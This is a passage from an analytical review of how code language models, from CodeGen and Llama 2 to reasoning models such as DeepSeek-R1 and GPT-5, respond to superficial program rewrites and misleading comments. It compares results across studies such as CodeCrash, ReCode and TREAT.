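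That is good evidence that the large models of 2023 were sensitive to these edits, but much weaker evidence that the attack transferred from the small network. The experiment had no control group with random edits, and five random changes might have caused as many failures. A stricter test would also check whether the large models failed more often on functions where the attack had worked against the small network than on functions where it hadn't.

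The code's format may also have caused some failures. The small network takes Python without indentation as input, and Zhang and colleagues gave the large models the same stripped text. Indentation determines which lines belong to a condition in Python, so without it a reader can't always tell where an inserted dead branch ends and the real code resumes.

Their defenses are perhaps more informative than the attack. They asked GPT-4 to write an instruction for undoing the edits, and it wrote one that said to remove dead code and inserted print statements and to restore the original names. With this instruction in the prompt, GPT-4 failed on 3.9% of the rewritten functions. It also failed on 5.0% of the originals, all of which it had named correctly without the instruction, so the rewrites no longer visibly raised its failure rate. GPT-3.5 failed on 6.1% of the rewritten functions and 5.7%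 of the originals. Another instruction, which GPT-4 wrote from examples without a description of the edits, closed the gap about as well. Both models could evidently disregard most of these edits when instructed to.

### What the results say about later models

A fine-tuned encoder can't take such an instruction. It processes the program once and outputs a label, without tracing what the code does on any input. A successful ALERT attack shows that the classifier relied on names, but not that neural networks in general can't understand a renamed program.

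Yefet and colleagues retrained code2vec with every variable name hidden, then tested it on methods whose names the original model had predicted perfectly. The retrained model scored an F1 of 90, so most of those methods were recognizable without variable names, even though changing a single variable name could fool the original model 94% of the time.

A model that traces a program in text can fail in different ways from an encoder, such as by losing count in a loop. It may also be less easily misled by a variable's name, because each step depends on the code. We therefore can't predict how often such a model will fail from the encoders' failure rates. ALERT is also hard to apply to it, because ALERT needs many queries per program and a confidence score for each answer. A reasoning model may write pages before it answers and give no usable score at the end.

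Comparing a newer model's five-point drop under random rewrites with ALERT's 54% would therefore greatly exaggerate the progress. Older models' results under random rewrites are a better baseline, and those rewrites often did little harm. In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, none of the eight kinds of random rewrite lowered either model's F1 by more than 4 points. Scores on such different tasks are only roughly comparable, but a small drop under random rewrites does not by itself show that a newer model is more robust.

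One early result suggests that more training data can make models less sensitive to superficial changes. Rabin and colleagues trained each of their models separately on collections of about 700,000, 4 million and 16 million Java methods. Their counts imply that renaming a variable made code2vec lose 34% of its correct predictions with the smallest collection, 27% with the middle one and 17% with the largest. They tested each version on programs from its own collection, so differences between the programs may explain part of the improvement. GGNN lost only 4% with the smallest collection and did not improve with more data.

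## Size comparisons within model families

Pretrained encoders and today's language models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of size. Small and large models from the same family allow a cleaner comparison because they share a design and were trained on similar data.

Within a family, larger models often train on more data too. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, use "model size" to cover both parameter count and training data, because developers usually increase them together. Fine-tuning can matter more than either. In *TREAT* (2025), the performance of the general-purpose Qwen2.5 72B dropped by an average of 31% on altered programs, compared with 26% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a smaller model with extra training on code. Lam and colleagues also found the Coder model more robust of the two, although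 larger GPT-4o and Claude models were more robust than smaller ones in the same families. Among models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Spiess and colleagues found that the 14-billion-parameter version outscored the 32-billion-parameter one.

Most families also come in only a few sizes, so an apparent trend may be due to chance. Larger models are usually more accurate on the original programs, so the choice of sensitivity measure matters as much within a family as it does between unrelated models.

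### Worst-case accuracy in the CodeGen family

*ReCode* tested three sizes of CodeGen, a model family from 2022, on HumanEval and on MBPP, another collection of short Python problems. It edited the English description of the task, the function's name, the code itself and the code's layout. It used several specific edits for each of these, with five random versions of each edit. A model got credit for a problem only if it solved every version.

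Requiring a model to solve every version of a problem is a severe test. The edits to the code itself were three kinds of renaming, adding dead code, swapping operands and exchanging loop types, so a model could face up to 30 versions of one problem. On MBPP, the 2-billion-parameter model solved 45.0% of the original problems but only 2.7% in all versions. The 16-billion-parameter model solved 57.1% of the originals and 3.8% in all versions.

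The table below averages the published results over both benchmarks and all four kinds of edits.

| CodeGen-mono | 2 billion | 6 billion | 16 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original problems | 35.0% | 41.9% | 45.8% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 17.0% | 17.4% | 21.7% |
| Relative drop | 50% | 57% | 51% |
| Flips in either direction | 29% | 36% | 36% |

(The paper's text gives 17.4% as the worst-case accuracy of the smallest model, but in its tables that is the average for the middle one.)

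As in the single *ReCode* test described earlier, worst-case accuracy rose with model size, but the relative drop in accuracy was almost the same for the smallest and largest models. *ReCode* treats the rise in worst-case accuracy as evidence that larger models are more robust.

*ReCode* suggests that the rise in flips may be a sign of overfitting in larger models. A simpler explanation is that a more accurate model has more correct answers to lose. Some losses may also occur because the edits changed the prompt's meaning. When five people compared a sample of original and edited prompts, a majority judged that the meaning was fully preserved in 90% of cases, and a worst-case measure penalizes a model for even one faulty version.

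Training data made more difference than size. The models in the table are versions of CodeGen-multi with further training on Python. The average relative drop was 62% for the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen-multi and 59% for the 16-billion-parameter one. Extra Python training lowered the smaller model's drop by 12 percentage points, while making the model eight times larger lowered it by 3.

### Renamed variables and flipped conditions

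In *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of different rewrites separately. They rewrote correct solutions to programming problems, cut off the original and rewritten versions at the same place, and had models complete both. They then ran the completed programs on the problems' tests.

Hooda and colleagues measure the average size of the change, up or down, in a model's success rate on problems it could solve at least sometimes in their original form. They set the temperature to zero to limit random variation between runs, because that variation would inflate the measure.

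These are the results for the harder problems, which came from programming contests. Hooda and colleagues made 1,000 pairs of programs for each rewrite.

| Family | Sizes compared (billions) | Effect of random variable names | Effect of flipped conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 and 70 | 29.1% and 17.2% | 29.7% and 28.6% |
| Code Llama | 7 and 34 | 22.2% and 16.5% | 27.0% and 32.0% |
| PaLM 2 | 64 and 340 | 18.2% and 15.6% | 26.4% and 27.3% |

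Larger models handled random names better in all three families. But size made almost no difference to how well Llama 2 and PaLM 2 handled flipped conditions, where the condition is negated and its branches are swapped, and the larger Code Llama handled them worse than the smaller one. On the easier problems from HumanEval and MBPP, flipping conditions had a smaller effect on the larger models, by about five points for PaLM 2 and four for Llama 2. This evidence is weaker because only 103 of those programs had a condition that could be flipped.

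One example suggests why flipped conditions are harder. A function finds the largest sum along a path through a triangle of numbers. The original code checks whether the left-hand number below is greater than the right-hand one and, if so, adds the left-hand number. Hooda and colleagues changed "greater than" to "less than or equal to" and cut the program off just after the condition, so the correct continuation was to add the right-hand number. StarCoder still added the left-hand one, which made the function pick the smaller number every time.

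StarCoder may have followed the more common pattern in its training data, where `>` appears 3.8 times as often as `<=`. Replacing `>` with `<=` changed the model's success rate by 16.9%, while the reverse replacement changed it by 1.5%. Hooda and colleagues found the same imbalance for two other pairs of operators. This is limited evidence, from three operator pairs and one model, but it fits the idea that rewrites hurt performance more when they turn common code into rare code.

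Replacing variable names with random ones removes a clue to what each variable does, but a better model can recover that information from the rest of the code. Flipping a condition leaves the names intact but makes the most familiar continuation wrong. A larger model may have learned that continuation better, so the benefit of size is less obvious here than with random names.

### Swapping two built-in functions

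Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested this kind of conflict directly. Python has built-in functions such as `len`, which returns the length of a list or text, and `print`, which displays something on the screen. A programmer can swap their names with a single line:

```python
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

After the first line, `print` returns a length and `len` displays its argument, so the function should end with `len(print(x))`, not the usual `print(len(x))`.

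Miceli-Barone and colleagues built 1,000 such problems from real functions in 559 GitHub repositories. Each function had a written description and used at least two built-in functions, and a line at the top swapped two of them. The models didn't have to write anything. The researchers calculated the probability that each model gave to two continuations, the original code and a version that respected the swap. If those probabilities are *p*(habit) and *p*(swap), the loss on a problem is

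−ln [ *p*(swap) / (*p*(swap) + *p*(habit)) ]

A model with no preference would have a loss of 0.69. A model that gave the correct continuation 10% of the total probability would have a loss of 2.3, and one that gave it 1% would have a loss of 4.6.

Every model ranked the habitual continuation above the correct one, so accuracy was zero at every size. In some families, larger models ranked the wrong answer higher by a wider margin, an example of inverse scaling, in which performance gets worse as models grow. Larger models didn't fail more often, though the paper's title suggests that they did.

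| Family | Number of models | Sizes (billions) | Correlation between size and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 6 | 0.125 to 13 | 0.94 |
| GPT-3 | 4 | 0.35 to 175 | 0.97 |
| InstructGPT | 4 | 0.35 to 175 | 0.94 |
| CodeGen-multi | 4 | 0.35 to 16 | 0.46 |
| CodeGen-mono | 4 | 0.35 to 16 | 0.10 |
| Codex | 2 | 12 and 175 | −1.00 |
| FLAN-T5 | 5 | 0.08 to 11 | 0.01 |

A positive correlation means that larger models did worse. This trend was clear in OPT and GPT-3, which were trained mainly on ordinary text, and in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions. The trend was mostly flat in CodeGen and erratic in FLAN-T5.

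Codex, which OpenAI trained on code, was the only family that seemed to improve with size. But this trend is based on only two models, and any two different points give a perfect correlation. The models OpenAI made by fine-tuning the larger Codex model on human demonstrations did worse than the plain GPT-3 of the same size.

### Why a larger model might prefer the wrong answer

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) collected similar failures through a public contest in which 11 of 99 entries won prizes. One winning task redefined π as 462 and asked a question that depended on the new value. Larger models tended to keep using its usual value.

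McKenzie and colleagues propose that a language model draws on both the patterns it learned in training and the text of the prompt, and that larger models rely more on the training patterns. In the swap test, a model that has learned Python well will be almost certain that code for opening a file uses `open`. If it doesn't account for the swap, its loss on this test rises as it gets better at predicting ordinary code.

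A second experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues supports this explanation. They swapped less standard functions from the repositories themselves or from outside libraries. Larger GPT-3 models still did worse, but the preference for the wrong answer was weaker across the family, as we would expect if models had weaker habits for less common functions.

The trend is not a reliable guide to today's models. McKenzie and colleagues report that performance on several of the contest tasks fell with size at first and then recovered in the largest models. The effect of longer reasoning also differs from the effect of more parameters. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found little inverse scaling on tasks from the contest when reasoning models reasoned for longer.

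### A test of consistent renaming

The swap test also measures something different from an ordinary rewrite, because swapping the names changes the correct answer. If a tester renames a variable in an output-prediction question, the correct answer stays the same, and a model can succeed by ignoring the names.

Suppose *g* renames things in a program *P*, and *f(P)* is the correct answer for that program. Ordinary renaming tests check for invariance:

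*f(g(P))* = *f(P)*

The swap test checks for equivariance, meaning that renaming the program renames the answer in the same way:

*f(g(P))* = *g(f(P))*

A model that ignored every change of name would score perfectly on the ordinary test and fail every problem in the swap test. It would fail because it ignored a line that mattered, which is almost the opposite of being too sensitive to superficial changes. Inverse scaling on the swap test is therefore poor evidence that larger models are more easily confused by renamed variables, and Hooda and colleagues' results suggest the opposite.

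Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested chat models. These didn't provide the probabilities needed for the original test, so the researchers showed each model both complete programs and asked which was more likely to be correct. Guessing would have scored 50%. Two Claude models scored 10% to 18%, and the presumably larger one did better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored less than 4%.

They also describe a conversation in which GPT-4 failed to complete `print_len` even with hints, though the transcript is a little more favorable. GPT-4 first wrote `print(len(x))`, explained correctly what the swap did, and then wrote `len(x)`. When the user asked whether that was right, it wrote `len(print(x))`, which is correct. It could evidently work out the consequences of the swap, but it didn't do so without prompting.

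### Swapped operators in newer models

Two later studies ran similar tests on newer models. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a small language that resembles C. Each prompt contained a program and the language's formal rules, and the model had to predict the final values of the variables. In one condition, the rules swapped the meanings of common operators, so that `+` meant subtraction and `<` meant "greater than". Most models could match individual rules to plain-English descriptions, so an inability to read the notation probably doesn't explain their failures.

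On short programs written by people, Qwen2.5 14B with step-by-step reasoning fell from 70% to 2% after the swap, and Qwen2.5 32B fell from 77% to 8%. The versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 81% to 2% at 14B and from 93% to 21% at 32B. When the researchers wrote the rules in a more fine-grained notation, all four models scored 4% or less after the swap. These scores are too close to zero for a useful comparison of the drops by model size.

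Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better, scoring 97% and 98% after the swap in the two notations, so a language model can override these habits. QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, scored 71% in one notation but only 7% in the other. It is about the same size as the larger Qwen2.5 models, so having 32 billion parameters doesn't by itself prevent a model from following a swap. On machine-generated programs, which were typically almost 800 lines long, even Gemini's accuracy fell from 69% to 26% in one notation and to 39% in the other.

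Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, gave models the simpler task of predicting whether a program in the same language runs successfully and, if not, which rule it breaks. Like Thimmaiah and colleagues, they included a condition in which unfamiliar symbols replaced the usual operators and keywords, but they tested more sizes per family. The scores below are for short, human-written programs in one of the two notations, with every model reasoning step by step.

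| Model | Usual symbols | Swapped operators | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 94% | 76% | 54% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 99% | 79% | 77% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 99% | 79% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 32% | 25% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 69% | 49% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 96% | 74% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99% | 81% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | 91% | 69% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99% | 77% | 98% |

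Swapping operators lowered most of these models' scores by about 20 points, whatever their size. The smallest Qwen model dropped only 7 points, but it had few correct answers to begin with. With unfamiliar symbols, however, Ministral's drop shrank from 40 points to 8 as the model grew, and DeepSeek-Qwen's shrank from 10 to 1. Qwen2.5-Coder was less consistent, and on longer programs translated by a language model, its larger versions dropped more than its smaller ones.

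The drop from swapped operators may stay close to 20 points because models miss division by zero. Marinov and colleagues found that models became worse at recognizing this error, and they suggest that the models still expected the usual division symbol. Programs with the error make up one-sixth of the test, so missing all of them would lower the score by about 17 points. If this accounts for most of the drop, larger models improved at nearly everything else but still expected the usual symbol. Mislabeled programs could also keep the drop near 20 points, since even a model that followed the rules perfectly would lose those points.

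### What size alone has changed

Larger models usually solve more rewritten programs than smaller ones, but much of that gain comes from being more accurate in general. The best evidence that size also reduces sensitivity comes from changes to names. Random names hurt the larger models less in all three model families that Hooda and colleagues tested. In Marinov and colleagues' tests on short programs, unfamiliar symbols hurt the larger Ministral and DeepSeek-Qwen models less than the smaller ones. The evidence shows no consistent benefit from size when a rewrite makes a familiar answer wrong, such as by flipping a condition or swapping operators.

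In CodeGen, GPT-3, Llama 2 and the other models from before 2025, increasing model size alone did not reliably remove sensitivity to superficial program changes. These older results are not enough to predict how a current frontier model would behave. The newer comparisons include Ministral 3, but that family stops at 14 billion parameters. These comparisons also use swapped operators, which change what the code means, so they provide only indirect evidence about semantics-preserving transformations.

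Differences between models of the same size suggest that training deserves at least as much attention as size. Extra Python training helped CodeGen more than an eightfold increase in size did. QwQ followed swapped operators in one notation far more often than a distilled model of the same size.

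## Reasoning models in output-prediction stress tests

Reasoning training may reduce sensitivity to superficial changes more than increasing model size does. A reasoning model can write out a line-by-line trace of a program before predicting its output, and a correct trace doesn't depend on variable names.

### Why a written trace should help

Here is the running example with its meaningless names:

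```python
def f(qz):
    uw = 0
    for k in qz:
        if k % 2 == 0:
            uw += k
        else:
            uw += 0
    return uw
```

To predict the output for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, a model can write down the value of `uw` after each pass through the loop.

| `k` | `k % 2` | Line that runs | `uw` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before the loop) | | `uw = 0` | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | `uw += 0` | 0 |
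| 2 | 0 | `uw += k` | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | `uw += 0` | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | `uw += k` | 6 |

The function returns 6. Each row depends only on the stored values in the row above and the next operation. Using the original names would change the labels but not the numbers. A model that has to answer immediately can't write down such a record, so it may rely more on clues, such as a variable called `total` that suggests a sum.

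Tracing gives less protection against rewrites that make a program longer to follow. A model that gets 1% of decisions wrong, independently of each other, would get all eight decisions in this example right 92% of the time. Adding a dead branch inside the loop raises the number of decisions to twelve and lowers that figure to 89%.

Misleading text can also get into the trace. This version of the function still returns 6:

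```python
def f(nums):
    # Multiply the odd numbers together
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        print("n is odd, so multiply total by n")
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
        else:
            total += 0
    return total  # this is 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4]
```

A model that relies on the first comment may skip the trace and calculate 1 × 3 = 3. The print statement is harder to leave out because it runs, so a faithful trace includes its false message alongside the true values. The last comment matters after the trace, when the model has to choose between the 6 it calculated and the 3 given in the comment.

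### How CodeCrash changes the programs

Lam and colleagues built CodeCrash to test all of this. It has 1,279 questions, made from the 800 CRUXEval functions and the 479 LiveCodeBench samples. Before editing the programs, they removed existing comments and standardized the formatting so that differences in it wouldn't affect the comparison. They also ran every edited program to check it.

The structural edits replace names with placeholders, rewrite conditions in a roundabout but equivalent form, and insert code that has no effect. A combined rewrite applies all three. GPT-4o wrote the false comments, print messages and hints, and the researchers checked them by hand. The hints are more specific and more plausible than the comments and print messages, which are generic.

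Lam and colleagues tested 17 models without reasoning training, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the models answered immediately, their accuracy fell by an average of 23.2% relative to their accuracy on the original programs. With chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its steps first, the average relative drop was 13.8%. An earlier version of the paper, whose averages are almost identical, breaks the results down by model and edit. These are its average drops in percentage points for immediate answers:

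| Edit | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder names | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Roundabout conditions | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Inert code | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| Combined rewrite | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| False comments | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| False print messages | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| False hints | 7.1 | 17.8 |

Renaming hurts performance more on LiveCodeBench, where function names are more informative. Some of the stronger models lost the most, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each dropping by 16 to 18 points, while no Llama model dropped by more than 5. Lam and colleagues attribute this to a reliance on meaningful names. But contamination would produce the same pattern, because a name like `minPossibleSum` may help a model recall a LeetCode problem.

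Individual models also vary widely around these averages. On LiveCodeBench, the two Claude 3.5 models lost 31 and 32 points to false hints, but only 5 to 8 to false comments and print messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 13 points to false hints and more than 33 to each of the other two. A model's resistance to one kind of misleading text is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

### What chain-of-thought prompting changes

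Chain-of-thought prompting raised the 17 models' average accuracy on the original programs from 57% to 78%. Because this baseline rose so much, the choice of measure affects how the accuracy drops compare. The table below gives the average relative drop, the average drop in percentage points, and the change in odds, which is calculated from the average accuracies. In each cell, the first figure is for immediate answers and the second is for chain-of-thought answers.

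| Edit | Relative drop | Drop in points | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined rewrite | 24.6% → 14.6% | 14.0 → 10.7 | 1.8 → 1.7 |
| False comments | 24.1% → 14.9% | 13.5 → 11.0 | 1.7 → 1.7 |
| False print messages | 23.6% → 19.6% | 13.3 → 14.6 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| False hints | 19.7% → 6.2% | 11.1 → 4.6 | 1.6 → 1.3 |

Written steps clearly help against false hints on every measure, because a model that has worked out the answer itself relies less on a comment that states one. For the combined rewrite and false comments, the improvement is smaller in points than in relative terms, and it nearly disappears on the odds scale. There, written steps mostly made the models better at the task in general.

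False print messages lowered scores slightly more when the models wrote out their steps. Lam and colleagues observed that models tend to copy print statements into their reasoning and then misinterpret them. This fits the idea that writing out a trace exposes a model to text in the code that runs.

Instructing a model to ignore comments and other non-code elements helped only some of the time. When models answered immediately on LiveCodeBench, the instruction raised accuracy on programs with false comments by two points for DeepSeek-V3 and by almost nothing for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B. When models wrote out their steps first, DeepSeek-V3 improved from 70% to 82%, ten points below its accuracy on the original programs. GPT-4o improved from 87% to 89%, compared with 94% on the originals. The effect was weaker than in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where GPT-4 could disregard most inserted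 code and new names when a prompt told it to.

The results also depend on what the model has to predict. Lam and colleagues also tested the reverse task on CRUXEval, giving models an output and asking for an input that would produce it. False comments and print messages did not lower accuracy on average, and they raised it slightly when models answered immediately. Several inputs can be correct, and the false messages sometimes pointed models toward a simple one that happened to work. The combined rewrite still lowered accuracy by 27% when models answered immediately and by 20% when they wrote out their steps.

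*Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) found that when a request for code is altered, chain-of-thought prompting sometimes helps models write the code and sometimes hurts. The models' reasoning was more robust to structural changes in the request than to low-level noise in its wording. A smaller benefit is unsurprising here, because writing code from a request differs from tracing a finished program, where every step has a definite right answer.

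### Differences by model size

Lam and colleagues base their conclusion about size, to which the Gemini family is an exception, on a weighted average of the relative drops, in which the combined rewrite counts for half, false hints for a quarter, and false comments and print messages for an eighth each. Here are those averages for three families, again with the corresponding change in odds:

| Model | Relative drop, immediate | Relative drop, written steps | Change in odds, immediate | Change in odds, written steps |
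|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 20% | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30% | 27% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 24% | 16% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 23% | 11% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 19% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16% | 12% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 10% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 4% | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The relative drop generally shrinks as models get larger, which is a real improvement for users. On the odds scale, however, the three Llama models are almost equally sensitive when they answer immediately, even though the largest has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. Qwen2.5 improves with size when it answers immediately but not when it writes out its steps. As in the older families, higher accuracy explains much of the apparent gain.

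### Reasoning models under the same edits

Lam and colleagues also tested three reasoning models on CodeCrash: OpenAI's o3-mini at low and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1, and Alibaba's QwQ 32B. The table gives accuracy on the original programs and the drops in points, with CRUXEval first and LiveCodeBench second. Negative drops are gains in accuracy.

| Model | Original accuracy | Combined rewrite | False comments | False print messages | False hints |
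|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 97.6% / 99.0% | 1.8 / 0.6 | 4.3 / 12.3 | 1.0 / 3.6 | 10.9 / 19.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 98.1% / 100% | −0.1 / 0.2 | 3.5 / 5.6 | −0.9 / 0.6 | 13.1 / 28.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.4% / 99.8% | 1.3 / 1.3 | 3.4 / 2.7 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 2.3 / 0.6 |
| QwQ 32B | 93.3% / 99.0% | 0.9 / 0.2 | 3.1 / 4.6 | 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.8 / 1.0 |

The combined rewrite lowered these models' scores by less than two points, compared with about 14 points for the other models when they answered immediately. Each model answered each question only once, so many of the smaller differences may be noise.

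False comments did more harm than false print messages in every row. Chain-of-thought prompting produced the opposite pattern on average. The difference suggests that these models correctly treated printed messages as having no effect on the returned value. Lam and colleagues think that reasoning models still tend to treat comments as authoritative. That tendency is often useful in real projects, where programmers write comments to explain what code is supposed to do, but following a false comment in these tests is always a mistake because comments can't change the output.

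### The cost of resisting a false hint

False hints reduced the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ only slightly, but the models wrote far more reasoning before they answered. The table gives the average number of tokens (word fragments) in each model's reasoning on LiveCodeBench.

| Model | Original | Combined rewrite | False comments | False print messages | False hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
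| o3-mini, low effort | 240 | 543 | 265 | 280 | 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 1,084 | 2,632 | 2,136 | 1,972 | 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 906 | 1,618 | 1,512 | 1,094 | 2,597 |
| QwQ 32B | 1,518 | 2,488 | 1,669 | 1,751 | 3,713 |

Lam and colleagues report that false hints led to two to three times as many tokens. The combined rewrite lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on LiveCodeBench by only 1.3 points but made its reasoning 79% longer. Some of the extra reasoning is necessary, since a roundabout condition takes more steps to evaluate. Still, a test that records only accuracy would miss most of the rewrite's effect on this model.

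In a separate test on CRUXEval, Lam and colleagues gradually added false comments until every eligible place in the code had one. Average reasoning length grew from 1,391 to 1,814 tokens for QwQ but fell slightly, from 295 to 275, for Qwen2.5 72B with chain-of-thought prompting alone. The researchers attribute this to QwQ generating more reasoning to resolve each contradiction, while the prompted model tends to skip the comments and sometimes reaches a conclusion too early.

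On 4 of the 479 LiveCodeBench questions with false hints, QwQ generated more than 32,000 tokens without stopping. Lam and colleagues examined one of these cases closely. The correct output was −1, and the hint gave 12. QwQ calculated −1 early on. Its reasoning then referred to the hint, expressed doubt about the result and repeated the calculation. Later it went through one possible explanation after another for how the answer could be 12, and it ended with "Hmm" repeated more than 12,000 times.

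Lam and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse" and argue that it isn't a low-level glitch. They cite the running total of words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which fits a quadratic curve with an R² of 0.9991. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a running total can only rise and a smooth curve will often fit it well. The early part of the transcript is better evidence, since the repeated checking clearly starts with the hint. But the endless "Hmm" could be an ordinary repetition loop that began once the model had run out of new things to try. The failure affected fewer than 1% of the questions, and QwQ's overall accuracy with false hints fell by only about a percentage point.

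### The same edits on newer models

*TREAT* tested newer models on a different set of programs, changed using CodeCrash's combined rewrite and misleading text. The programs come from the practice sites GeeksforGeeks and HackerRank, with the function names hidden. Lam and his coauthor Michael Lyu also worked on *TREAT*, so it is a useful extension of CodeCrash but not an independent replication.

The table shows relative drops for all seven reasoning models and for five of the nine models that answered immediately. Negative numbers are gains.

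| Model | Average drop | False hints | False comments | False print messages | Combined rewrite | Original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning* | | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.5% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.8% | 5.9% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 4.4% | 98.6% |
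| o4-mini | 5.6% | 6.8% | 13.6% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.5% | 7.6% | 2.5% | 7.1% | 8.6% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.3% | 8.4% | 27.6% | 10.8% | 2.5% | 97.6% |
| *Immediate answers* | | | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.7% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 20.7% | 21.1% | 21.1% | 28.3% | 12.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.9% | 20.7% | 30.5% | 27.4% | 12.8% | 78.8% |
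| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 33.8% | 31.1% | 27.2% | 21.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30.9% | 42.4% | 25.0% | 37.1% | 18.9% | 63.5% |

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each dropped by 3% or less on average, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 dropped by more than 20%. The average drop was about 5% for the seven reasoning models and about 21% for the nine others. GPT-5's results don't support *TREAT*'s description of all the tested models as showing substantial degradation.

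As a group, the reasoning models lost the most accuracy to false comments, mainly because of o4-mini and Qwen3 235B. *TREAT* reports an average drop of 20.0% from false comments across all 16 models, but the figures in its own table average 16.0%, slightly less than for print messages. Qwen3 235B lost more than a quarter of its correct answers to false comments, while the smaller Qwen3 32B lost less than a twentieth. The larger model uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for any one token, so this isn't a clean comparison of sizes, but it does show that a model can do well on unmodified programs and still be misled by false comments. Claude Sonnet 4's largest drop came from the combined rewrite instead.

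GPT-5's scores are too close to 100% to reveal a small sensitivity. The published accuracies all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 208 programs, which would mean that GPT-5 got one original program wrong. If a rewrite halved GPT-5's odds of a correct answer, the model would get two wrong, and its accuracy would fall by half a point. Halving DeepSeek-V3's odds would lower its accuracy from 73% to 57%, a relative drop of over 20%. GPT-5's zero average therefore rules out large effects from these edits on programs of this difficulty, but it can't show that GPT-5 is less sensitive than DeepSeek-V3 to edits with modest effects.

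The drops from false comments are too large for this problem to explain. They amount to 28 programs for o4-mini, which originally missed only two, and 56 for Qwen3 235B, which originally missed only five.

Unusual inputs can make output prediction harder. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on 427 programs with ordinary, borderline and invalid inputs. Their accuracies ranged from 85% to 98%. A model near 85% would make enough mistakes to see whether rewriting the programs adds more.

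### Separating reasoning from everything else

The two groups of models in *TREAT* differ in more than reasoning. GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4o and had different training data, and no model was tested both with and without thinking. Reasoning may not explain the whole gap between the groups, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking had an average drop of 6.7%, almost the same as the 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking.

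DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 make a better pair, because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model. Lam and colleagues tested V3 with and without written steps, as well as R1. Combining their results on the two datasets gives these drops in points, with the change in odds in parentheses:

| Edit | V3, immediate | V3, written steps | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 67.8% | 89.5% | 97.0% |
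| Combined rewrite | 14.5 (1.8) | 8.9 (2.1) | 1.3 (1.4) |
| False comments | 17.5 (2.1) | 15.9 (3.1) | 3.1 (2.1) |
| False print messages | 13.0 (1.7) | 16.8 (3.2) | 0.4 (1.1) |
| False hints | 12.1 (1.7) | 3.1 (1.3) | 1.6 (1.6) |

R1 was much less sensitive than V3 to the combined rewrite and to false print messages, even on the odds scale. It also did better against false comments than V3 did when writing out its steps. These results are the best evidence in CodeCrash that reasoning training helps beyond raising accuracy and getting the model to write out steps. With false hints, however, R1's odds of a correct answer fell by a larger factor than those of V3 with written steps.

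R1's gain over V3 could come from longer reasoning as well as from the training, because V3 could write at most 2,000 tokens, while R1 averaged more than 900 on the original programs and sometimes used over 10,000. *TREAT* found no improvement in odds for the same two models, with an average factor of 2.4 for V3 and 2.5 for R1, but R1's figure is unstable because it missed only four of the original programs there. Spiess and colleagues compared models before and after distillation, which is another way to isolate the effect of training.

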